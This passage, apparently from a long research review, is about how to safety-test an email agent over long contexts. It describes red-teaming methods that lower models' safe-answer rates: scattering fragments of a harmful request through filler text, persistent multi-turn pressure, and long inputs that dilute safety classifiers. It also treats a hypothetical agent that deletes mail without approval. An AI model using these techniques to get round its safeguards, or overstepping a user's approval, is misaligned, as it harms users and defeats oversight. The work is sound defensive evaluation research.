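They also looked for the cause inside six of the classifiers. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, when it computes the next one. As harmless filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When they let the classifiers see only the unsafe text, the share of unsafe inputs caught rose from 48 to 70 per cent. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, the share dropped to 24 per cent. So shortening the input, including by compaction, doesn't help unless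 the unsafe text is kept.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found dilution at much shorter lengths. They fixed the number of harmful sentences in a list and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. The models then missed more of the harmful sentences and flagged more harmless ones by mistake, though the total number they flagged stayed about right. Their overall accuracy on both kinds of sentence was highest when about a quarter of the list was harmful, a far higher share than most mailboxes would contain.

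The results matter for oracles as well as for the systems under test. If a classifier grading 32,000-word transcripts catches only a quarter of the failures, a sample with no detected failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate four times as high as the rule of three gives. Splitting transcripts into chunks may help. Chen and colleagues report that classifying in chunks, with settings chosen according to length, improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22 per cent across five benchmarks. This can work only if at least one chunk looks unsafe on its own.

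### Harmful aims that no sentence states

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied inputs for which this condition fails. They split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which states the whole aim. They then scattered the fragments through filler text from books and added a neutral closing question. As a control, they inserted the request whole. They tested 15 models with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of filler.

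When the request was whole, an average of 100 per cent of answers were safe without filler and 95 per cent at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the request, the average was 55 per cent without filler, 43 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 42 per cent at 64,000. Splitting the request reduced the share of safe answers much more than lengthening the input did. The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as unsafe only if an AI judge gave it the highest of five scores for fulfilling the harmful aim. Partly harmful answers and confused ones counted as safe.

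The averages hide changes in opposite directions. The next table gives the share of safe answers for some of the models, averaged over three ways of splitting a request.

| Model | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 44% | 64% | 60% |
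| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

GPT-oss-120b was the safest of the 15 models without filler but ranked ninth at 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety hardly changed. GPT-5.1 became less safe and then partly recovered, while the Qwen model was safer with filler. Each condition used the same 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. A fall from 91 to 40 per cent is too large to be explained by chance.

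Fu and colleagues used harmless requests split in the same way to check whether the models were failing to put the fragments together. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95 per cent of the harmless requests but gave safe answers to between 40 and 53 per cent of the harmful ones. The position of the fragments made little difference. It seems that the model could often reconstruct a harmful request but didn't then treat it as something to refuse.

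More reasoning before the answer helped most on long inputs. Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe answers from 72 to 92 per cent without filler, and from 12 to 63 per cent at 64,000 tokens. A tester who compared the two settings only on short inputs would miss most of the improvement seen on long ones.

The mail agent can face the same difficulty without any attacker. Suppose the user approves the deletion of all newsletters, and 400,000 tokens later mentions that the messages from the school aren't really newsletters. No single message forbids deleting the school's mail, so both the agent and any oracle that grades the run have to combine the user's two statements.

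### Conversations with many turns

A session may also be long because the user persists with a request. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the persistent user, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

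For short conversations, they generated two candidate messages at every turn and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths per tree. For long ones, they followed 2,500 single conversations for each model and request, up to a depth of 101 messages, 51 of which were replies from the tested model. Between 85 and 100 per cent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 per cent at depth 11 and 15 to 44 per cent at depth 101.

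More aggressive requests don't seem to explain the decline. Later in the conversations, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions stay in the context window and make further ones more likely. They don't claim that length alone is the cause, because the number of turns, the repeated requests and the model's own earlier replies all grow together. A researcher could separate these factors by padding a short conversation to the same length with harmless talk.

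Llama Guard 4 may be unreliable as the classifier here, since it caught only 7 per cent of unsafe texts at 32,768 words in tests by Chen and colleagues. If it missed more unsafe replies as the conversations grew, though, the true decline would be steeper than the measured one. It may also wrongly flag a good reply that follows fifty harmful requests. As a first check, Salmani and Lewis compared scoring with and without the full conversation, and they left human grading to later work.

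All 2,500 conversations for each model and request also begin with the same prompt, so the experiment provides very little evidence about harmful requests in general. The conversations were not especially long by current standards. If a message averages 300 tokens, 101 messages come to about 30,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of a million-token window.

### What developers report

Developers run multi-turn tests before they release a model and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and risks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Again, the single-turn results did not predict the multi-turn results well.

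Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although some answers were longer and more detailed than was desirable where the aim was to reduce harm. On a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Results for the model without that prompt therefore don't describe claude.ai, and vice versa.

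OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models. Context can also help a model to be careful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safety in long single conversations improved by up to 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent for harm to others, when models made better use of what the user had said earlier.

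None of these comparisons states the number of turns or tokens, so they are hard to compare with the experiments. A result of "about as well as Mythos 5" would be reassuring about the mail agent if the test conversations ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but nearly irrelevant if they ran to ten messages. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

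Anthropic's newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, whose sections include sandbox escapes and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), but not input length. He concentrates on what is new, so the card may still contain tests that vary input length. The academic experiments cover neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6 Astra. The most recent models they tested include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4.

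### Factors for the mail agent

The experiments suggest seven properties that a test suite for the mail agent should vary. Software testers call each such property a factor and each of its values a level.

| Factor | Evidence that it matters | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the session | GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from 5% to 40% | seven bands, from 7,500 to 960,000 tokens |
| Share of the session taken up by the rule | classifiers lost 51 points with filler, 18 with copies | rule stated once; rule repeated in proportion to length |
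| Position of the rule | padding after the task did more damage than padding before it | start; middle; just before the request |
| Kind of filler | other tasks disturbed GPT-4.1-nano more than fiction did | newsletters; mail full of requests |
| Stated or inferred | 95% safe answers against 42% at 64,000 tokens | limits of the approval clear from one message; clear only from several |
| Persistence | safe replies fell to between 15% and 44% | one request to delete; fifty |
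| Reasoning effort | safe answers rose from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens | low; high |

None of these experiments tests an eighth factor, which is what happens when the context window fills up. The researchers used inputs that fit in the window, but an agent in a long session may be working from a summary of earlier material. Products now also differ in how they preserve that material. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve context, whereas earlier models relied on compaction. Results from a product that summarizes earlier material may not hold for one that retrieves it.

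The seven factors in the table have 672 combinations of levels. With 300 sessions for each, the tester would need about 200,000 sessions, and processing every input once would cost about $330,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Experiments on a single factor are much cheaper. Suppose the tester wants to know whether stating the rule only once raises the failure rate at 500,000 tokens from 2 to 4 per cent. She would need about 1,140 sessions per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Processing the inputs once would cost about $4,600 per condition, and if every session takes a hundred steps, rereading them at the price for cached text would add $11,400. This is a small expense for the company that sells the agent but a large one for a university group. Hadeliya and colleagues give their budget as the reason for testing so few models.

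### From one length to another

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models and found that safety on short inputs does not necessarily correlate with safety on long ones. Testers who save money by testing at only a few lengths may therefore be unable to estimate safety at the rest. The test cases average only 5,424 words, so the problem begins long before the context window is full.

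Extending a curve beyond the longest test is no more reliable. PolyGuard caught 92 per cent of unsafe texts at 256 words and 87 per cent at 4,096. If the tester assumes that each additional word lowers the rate by the same amount, she predicts 50 per cent at 32,768 words, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. If she assumes that each doubling lowers it by the same amount, which is how charts usually show the results, she predicts 83 per cent. She cannot tell from the two short results which assumption to choose. The first assumption, which works for PolyGuard, predicts that NemotronGuardV2 will catch nothing beyond about 5,500 words, but that classifier still caught a quarter of unsafe texts at 32,768 words.

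Estimates for lengths between two tested ones can be wrong, because performance may not change steadily between them. GPT-5.1's result was 72 per cent without filler and 61 per cent at 64,000 tokens. A straight line between those points gives about 69 per cent at 16,000 tokens, but the measured figure was 50. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and tests at those two lengths can't show where. Compaction is likely to cause sudden changes too. If a product compacts at 500,000 tokens, a session of 499,000 tokens still contains the rule word for word, but one of 501,000 may not.

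A tester who draws lengths at random does not have to guess how the failure rate varies with length. She divides the range from 7,500 to 960,000 tokens into seven bands, each with an upper limit twice that of the one before, and runs 300 sessions at random lengths in each band. If none of the 300 fails, the average failure rate over that band is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however much the rate varies within it. If the agent always failed in a narrow range covering 1 per cent of the band, 300 random sessions would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing this, whereas 300 sessions at one fixed length would expose it only if that length lay in the range. Models differ enough that the series needs to be repeated for each new one, which a developer can afford because reading all the inputs once costs about $3,400.

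## Studies of coverage measured inside the model

The mail agent's tester can vary only the properties she has thought of. If the agent fails when a mailbox mixes two languages, and language is not one of her factors, she may cover every combination of the others and never see the failure. Statement coverage avoids this weakness because the list of statements comes from the program itself. Several research groups have tried to get a similar list from neural networks by recording which internal parts respond to each test.

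### Counting active neurons

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier units into one output, its activation. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. If N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite and f(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, neuron coverage is

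NC(T) = |{n in N : f(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

Neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that a test suite activates, is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. A neuron whose output is zero has no effect on later layers, much as a line that doesn't run has no effect on a program's result. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons, so neuron coverage could at least be used to distinguish a small test suite from a large one.

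Their tool changed inputs step by step to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It used disagreement as its oracle, the check for whether an output was wrong. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a driving network that steered correctly on one image but into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. Because the tool also searched for disagreement directly, these errors are weak evidence that coverage helped to find them.

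A 2018 system called DeepGauge made the measure finer. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's activations during training, divides the range into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, tests that produce activations of 0.5, 3.2 and 3.9 reach two of the ten sections. Other DeepGauge criteria count activations outside the range, such as 12. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also describes a version that counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

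Researchers soon questioned whether these coverage measures were useful. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier tools probably succeeded because they searched for adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause an error), not because they achieved high coverage. Another 2019 paper reported its finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a biased selection of answers.

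### Errors and harmless typos

Most of this work used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on language models: the original measure, three from DeepGauge, two based on how the neurons in a layer vary together, and one based on causal links between layers. The paper reports five models in its introduction and six later, and most of its tables show three: BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion weights. The inputs were short texts, such as news items and pairs of questions, cut off at 128 or 256 tokens.

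The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and two sets of altered copies. In one set, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same, while in the other, similar changes made it wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should increase it clearly more than the first.

Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, and it rose only slightly more with the copies that caused errors than with the harmless ones. The strong-activation criterion counts neurons pushed above their training range. In decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots, coverage by this criterion rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.6 with those that caused errors. Across all criteria and model types, Ren and colleagues report an average extra gain from errors of 0.32 per cent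 in the abstract and 0.28 per cent in the results, while the values in their table average 0.23 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that allowed a test, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to tell a tester whether her suite exposes errors.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared three suites: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 near-copies of a small subset of those texts, and a larger set of such near-copies. The scores ranked the suites as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Another test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 from two classes. The scores ranked these correctly in 30 of 33 cases.

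Part of this second result is automatic. Adding texts can't reduce the number of covered neurons, so 5,000 texts can't score lower than 2,500 of the same texts. Scores on the two criteria based on variation within a layer can fall, and these criteria caused many of the wrong rankings. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise the original version of this measure because adding tests can lower its score and the order of the tests can affect it. They also question judging criteria against an assumed ranking of test suites, a practice Ren and colleagues adopted from the earlier work.

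A measure of variety can still be useful. If the mail agent's tester has a program write 300 mailboxes, she might see from a low score that they are variants of a few templates, but she couldn't tell from the score whether any of them leads the agent to delete mail without approval.

### Does coverage help to generate failures?

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they generated new tests. They began with 1,000 texts and altered them with synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. Altered texts that caused an error counted as successes. Those that caused no error but raised coverage went back into the queue to be altered again. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts caused errors.

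| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations outside the training range, on either side | 1,815 |
| Activations above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the improvement as 4.56 per cent and the introduction as 3.35 per cent. The table supports the abstract, since 2,045 out of 10,000 is 4.56 percentage points more than 1,589 out of 10,000. No table gives the 3.35 per cent figure. The relative increase is 29 per cent, but only when all three criteria are used. The gain from neuron coverage alone was 15 texts, which could easily be chance.

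Even the larger gain may not come from coverage. The unguided method altered only the original texts, while the guided method could alter a text that it had already altered. More heavily altered texts might cause more errors regardless of their effect on the neurons, and using three criteria allows more texts to be altered again. A fair control would return the same number of altered texts to the queue, chosen at random. Unguided generation would need about 12,900 texts to produce 2,045 errors, so guidance is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than running the model on 2,900 extra texts.

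### Coverage of harmful concepts

Most neurons have nothing to do with safety, so a prompt about a new recipe may activate as many of them as a new kind of attack. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to count only the activity that matters for harmful requests. Their three design principles were that rephrasing a harmful prompt should add little coverage, harmless prompts should add little, and jailbreaks that work should add a lot.

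RACC begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories such as violence and fraud. The tester runs the model on each prompt and records its hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Wei and colleagues used layers 15 to 18 of 32 and averaged the resulting scores. They subtracted the mean hidden state μ and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the hidden states vary along each. They kept 64 directions.

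Every test x then gets a score on each direction v_j:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the hidden state for that test. Six criteria turn these scores into coverage. Two of them use 32 clusters, which group the calibration prompts by their scores.

| Criterion | What the tests must reach | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | a score above 5 on the direction | 64 directions |
| Top-k feature | a direction among the two highest for some test | 64 directions |
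| Feature intensity | each of ten ranges of scores on every direction | 640 ranges |
| Semantic cluster | at least one test closest to the cluster's centre | 32 clusters |
| Pairwise concept | scores above 2.5 on both directions in one test | 2,016 pairs |
| Cluster boundary | a test assigned to the cluster but more than 8 from its centre | 32 clusters |

Wei and colleagues tested Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, which have about 7 billion weights each. They started from a suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of prompts of different kinds. The next table gives the average change in coverage for two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The neuron columns average five older criteria.

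| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Unlike RACC, the older criteria show the largest increase in a safety suite's coverage when a tester adds harmless questions. This also made them poor at choosing tests. In a pool where half the prompts were harmless or rephrased, the older criteria had selected 25 per cent of the useful SorryBench prompts by the halfway point, which is fewer than random selection would have, while RACC had selected 70 per cent.

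The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. On average, jailbreaks added more coverage than other harmful prompts, but for Vicuna on SorryBench the gains were almost identical, at 7.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues later varied the thresholds on Vicuna and wrote that jailbreaks still added substantially more. But in their table for the first three criteria on SorryBench, other harmful prompts added more in every setting where either kind added anything. With the default threshold for safety features, other harmful prompts added 3.2 per cent and jailbreaks added nothing.

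### What goes into the calibration set

RACC needs few calibration prompts, but more than ten. With ten, jailbreaks raised Vicuna's coverage score on SorryBench by 0.7 per cent, less than the 1.0 per cent from rephrased prompts. This is unsurprising, because ten points vary around their mean in at most nine independent directions. With 20 calibration prompts, jailbreaks raised the score more than rephrased prompts did, as they should. With 100, jailbreaks raised it by 10.2 per cent and rephrased prompts by 2.8 per cent.

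The RACC score also depends on a suite's topics. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm, then scored three suites of 100 prompts, each covering two categories. The score was 10 per cent lower for the suite that shared only one category with the calibration set than for the suite that shared both, and 25 per cent lower for the suite that shared none. The researchers present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But the suite that shared none still scored three-quarters as high as the one that shared both, so a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that a suite tests the harms the tester cares about.

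One reason may be that the calibration set contains only harmful prompts. The analysis therefore finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, possibly in wording and length, rather than how they differ from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues examined five of the directions on Vicuna and matched them to deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Yet the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a reasonable question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

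The second principle is a problem for the mail agent, because the agent can break its rule in a session where every message is harmless and the user only wants a tidy mailbox. A method designed to ignore harmless inputs could give that session almost no credit. The tester would need to calibrate on sessions that encourage the agent to delete without approval, and nobody has shown that a model represents this encouragement in directions that stay the same from one mailbox to another.

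An evaluator would also need access to hidden states, which customers of closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 do not have. Anthropic could run RACC on Claude, but an outside evaluator would have to rely on Anthropic's figures or test an open-weight model. Wei and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

### Which token should count?

In an image classifier, a neuron's activation f(n, x) is usually one number or a small grid of numbers. A language model computes a separate set of activations for every token, so a session of a million tokens produces a million numbers per neuron, and the tester has to decide how to combine them.

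Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured neuron coverage for jailbreaks on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and recorded activations at the last token of each, which can reflect the whole question because it can draw on all the tokens before it. In the attention layers, adding 500 rephrased questions raised coverage by 3 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for 500 jailbreaks.

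Zhou and colleagues then let the models generate ten more tokens and measured coverage after each. In the three larger models, the difference between attacks and rephrased questions shrank as the answer went on. The researchers concluded that the last token of the question is the best place to measure. They also noted that attacks raised coverage more than rephrased questions did even in models without safety training, perhaps because the attacks used unusual templates and instructions. As with the typos, the higher coverage may have been due to the novelty of the inputs rather than their danger.

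Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all tokens. Wei and colleagues do not say which token's hidden state they used. The choice of tokens may change the score only moderately when prompts are twenty tokens long, but with a million tokens it determines what the score can measure.

Averaging activations over a long input hides rare events. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 throughout one 500-token message and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.5 in a session of 1,000 tokens, which exceeds a coverage threshold of 0.25, but only 0.0005 in a session of a million tokens, so there the neuron counts as uncovered. Any two long sessions of ordinary mail will have similar averages, even if only one contains the message that makes the agent fail. Chen and colleagues found a similar dilution in the attention of safety classifiers.

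### How one long input can fill the score

The most direct extension of the original definition is to count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold on any token. This causes the reverse problem. If a neuron does so on a share p of tokens, and tokens are independent, an input of L tokens covers it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If firings are independent across tokens, a neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of firing at least once in an input of 1,000 tokens and a 99.995 per cent chance in an input of a million.

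| How often the neuron fires | One input of 1,000 tokens | One input of a million tokens | 100 inputs of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 63% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| Once in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| Once in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

Under this assumption, only the total number of tokens matters. One session of a million tokens covers as much as a thousand separate tests of 1,000 tokens, even if the session contains only newsletters and the agent never has to decide whether to delete anything. Once the score is near its maximum, later tests can barely raise it, however dangerous the behaviour they reveal.

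Real tokens are not independent. A neuron that responds to Portuguese will fire repeatedly in a Portuguese message and perhaps nowhere else in the mailbox. If a neuron still fires on one token in 100,000 overall, but in bursts of 100 tokens, a burst begins about once in 10 million tokens. A session of a million tokens then has a 9.5 per cent chance of covering the neuron, compared with 99.995 per cent if each token were independent. Saturation therefore depends on how varied the mail is as well as on its length. These figures are illustrative and do not predict any particular model's score.

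Short inputs can already nearly saturate neuron coverage. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the starting suites activated between 99 and 100 per cent of neurons at the thresholds they used. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 short texts covered all of BERT's neurons and 97 per cent of Llama-2's at a threshold of 0.25, even with averaging. Two of RACC's criteria also had almost no room to improve on Qwen, where the starting suites covered at least 99 per cent of the safety features and practically all the pairs.

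### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. In Ren and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.75 lowered Llama-2's coverage from 97 to 37 per cent and made differences between suites easier to see. Long inputs would need an extreme threshold. For a million-token session to have only a 1 per cent chance of covering a neuron, the neuron can exceed the threshold on only about one token in 100 million. To observe this ten times, the tester needs about a billion tokens, or a thousand full sessions, for each new model. RACC can set some thresholds from the calibration prompts, but Wei and colleagues tested this option only on short inputs.

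A tester could also require tests to activate combinations of neurons together. Two neurons that each fire once in 1,000 tokens fire together once in a million tokens if they are independent. A million-token session would still have a 63 per cent chance of covering that pair. But a single network with 132,000 neurons, about the total across the 15 networks in the DeepXplore study, has 8.7 billion pairs. Ren and colleagues excluded criteria based on larger combinations because the computation they require grows exponentially.

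Measuring at a fixed number of points seems more promising. For the mail agent, these would naturally be the last tokens before it chooses an action, especially a deletion. A session with a hundred steps then supplies a hundred sets of activations whether it contains 10,000 tokens or a million, so extra newsletters do not raise the score merely by adding tokens. The activations can still reflect earlier mail, but the model may have detected something 400,000 tokens earlier that leaves no visible trace in them at the moment of decision. Zhou and colleagues' results give some support for this choice, but their inputs were questions, not long agent sessions. Ren and colleagues leave the selection of particular tokens to future work.

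Whatever the tester counts, she can compare suites with equal numbers of tokens, so that longer inputs don't score higher just because they are longer. If her suite of difficult sessions scores no higher than the same number of tokens of ordinary mail, the score is no reason to prefer it.

None of these studies tested a repair on long inputs. A useful experiment would adapt Ren and colleagues' comparison of harmless and harmful typos. A researcher with an open-weight model could build pairs of 500,000-token mailboxes that differ in one message, with the agent obeying the deletion rule in one and breaking it in the other. The researcher could then add equal numbers of rule-following and rule-breaking sessions to a common test suite and measure coverage just before each deletion decision. If the rule-breaking sessions added no more coverage than the others, the score would at best measure how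 varied the mailboxes are.

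## Combinatorial test designs and the evidence for them

Testers cannot yet get a usable list of what to exercise in a language model from its neuron activations, so the mail agent's tester has to write her own list of factors. Testing every combination of their levels requires too many tests, and varying one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when two conditions are present at once. Combinatorial testing is a compromise in which the tester picks a small number t and makes sure that every combination of levels of any t factors occurs in at least one test.

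### Every pair in four tests

Take three factors with two levels each: whether the session has run past a compaction, whether a message in the mailbox asks for something to be deleted, and whether one of the agent's tools returns an error. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of levels:

| Test | Compaction | Message asks for deletion | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
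| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations (no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes). Such a table is called a covering array of strength 2, and its coverage is called pairwise. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same design for three switches.

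If the agent always breaks its rule when a compaction and a deletion request coincide, test 4 exposes the fault. If the agent breaks the rule only when a tool error also occurs, no test exposes the fault, because no row contains three yeses.

The reduction in tests, compared with testing every setting, grows with the number of factors. A panel of 34 on-off switches has 17 billion settings, but 33 tests cover every combination of any three switches and 85 cover every combination of any four, because each test covers many combinations at once (5,984 triples, for example). Covering every combination of any t factors, when there are n factors with v levels each, takes a number of tests that grows roughly in proportion to v^t log n. The suite therefore grows much faster with extra levels than with extra factors, and raising t by one multiplies its size by about v.

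Testers can also measure the coverage of an existing suite. In one of the guide's examples, four tests of four switches include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79 per cent. A stricter definition counts only the pairs of switches that are tested in all four combinations of settings. Two of the six pairs meet it, so coverage is 33 per cent.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure?

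A pairwise suite is certain to find a fault only if two levels are enough to trigger it. NIST researchers therefore went through failure reports and counted the conditions that each failure needed. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. The 2010 guide brings together six systems. Its table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions:

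| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security products | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Pairwise testing would thus have missed 3 per cent of the medical device failures but 38 per cent of those in network security products. The collision-avoidance figures come from errors that researchers planted. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, a single condition was enough to trigger 93 per cent, and none needed more than three.

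A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, adds data from MySQL, Apache and other systems, and reports that nobody has seen a failure involving more than six variables. From such data NIST derives its "interaction rule" that nearly all failures involve six or fewer variables. If that holds for a system, testing every combination of values for up to six variables is almost as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

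The records behind the rule are incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the databases contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A failure that needs ten conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so engineers may never diagnose it. The observed maximum of six conditions may therefore partly reflect what engineers can diagnose.

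Applying the rule to language models raises a more serious difficulty. According to the guide, the pattern arises because most decisions in ordinary code involve few variables. Of 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74 per cent used one variable and 94 per cent used at most two. A neural network has no such branches, so this explanation applies only to the ordinary code around the model, and testers need new evidence on whether the rule holds for the model itself.

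In 1999 NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried an AI expert system that planned its operations. In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues cited a study in which testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of certain bugs in the planning software, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

### Eight factors for the mail agent

The tester's list keeps length, position and filler from the controlled experiments and adds properties of agent sessions that those experiments did not vary.

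| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Total length in tokens | 1,000; 100,000; 500,000; 900,000; 3 million |
| Position of the rule | start; one third in; two thirds in; just before the final request |
| Filler type | newsletters; personal mail; mail full of requests; automatic notices |
| Compactions | none; one; two or more |
| Competing instruction | none; in a received message; from the user, who wants fewer questions |
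| Language | English; Portuguese; both |
| Earlier approvals | none; one; twenty |
| Tool errors | none; some |

Total length counts text that a summary has since replaced, so it can exceed the million-token window. The tester also needs to control when the agent compacts, so that she can vary the number of compactions separately from length. Suppose she can set the compaction threshold anywhere from 20,000 tokens to the full window.

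The eight factors have 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 12,960 full combinations, but only 316 pairs of levels and 2,094 triples. Each session covers 28 of the pairs and 56 of the triples. Pairwise coverage takes at least 20 sessions, because length and position have 20 combinations and a session can have only one of them. Three-way coverage takes at least 80, because length, position and filler have 80 combinations. A covering array generated by a program may need a few more sessions than these minimums.

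With equal numbers of sessions at each length, the average session is about 900,000 tokens long. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, reading each input once costs $144 for 20 sessions and $576 for 80.

Her choice of levels matters as much as how she combines them. The guide recommends testing on both sides of any value where behaviour should change. If a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300 and the programmer wrote "less than 300", only a test at exactly $300 shows the mistake. For the mail agent, the obvious boundary is the compaction threshold. Adding one length just below it and one just above raises the minimum number of sessions from 20 to 28 for pairs, and from 80 to 112 for triples.

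### Impossible combinations

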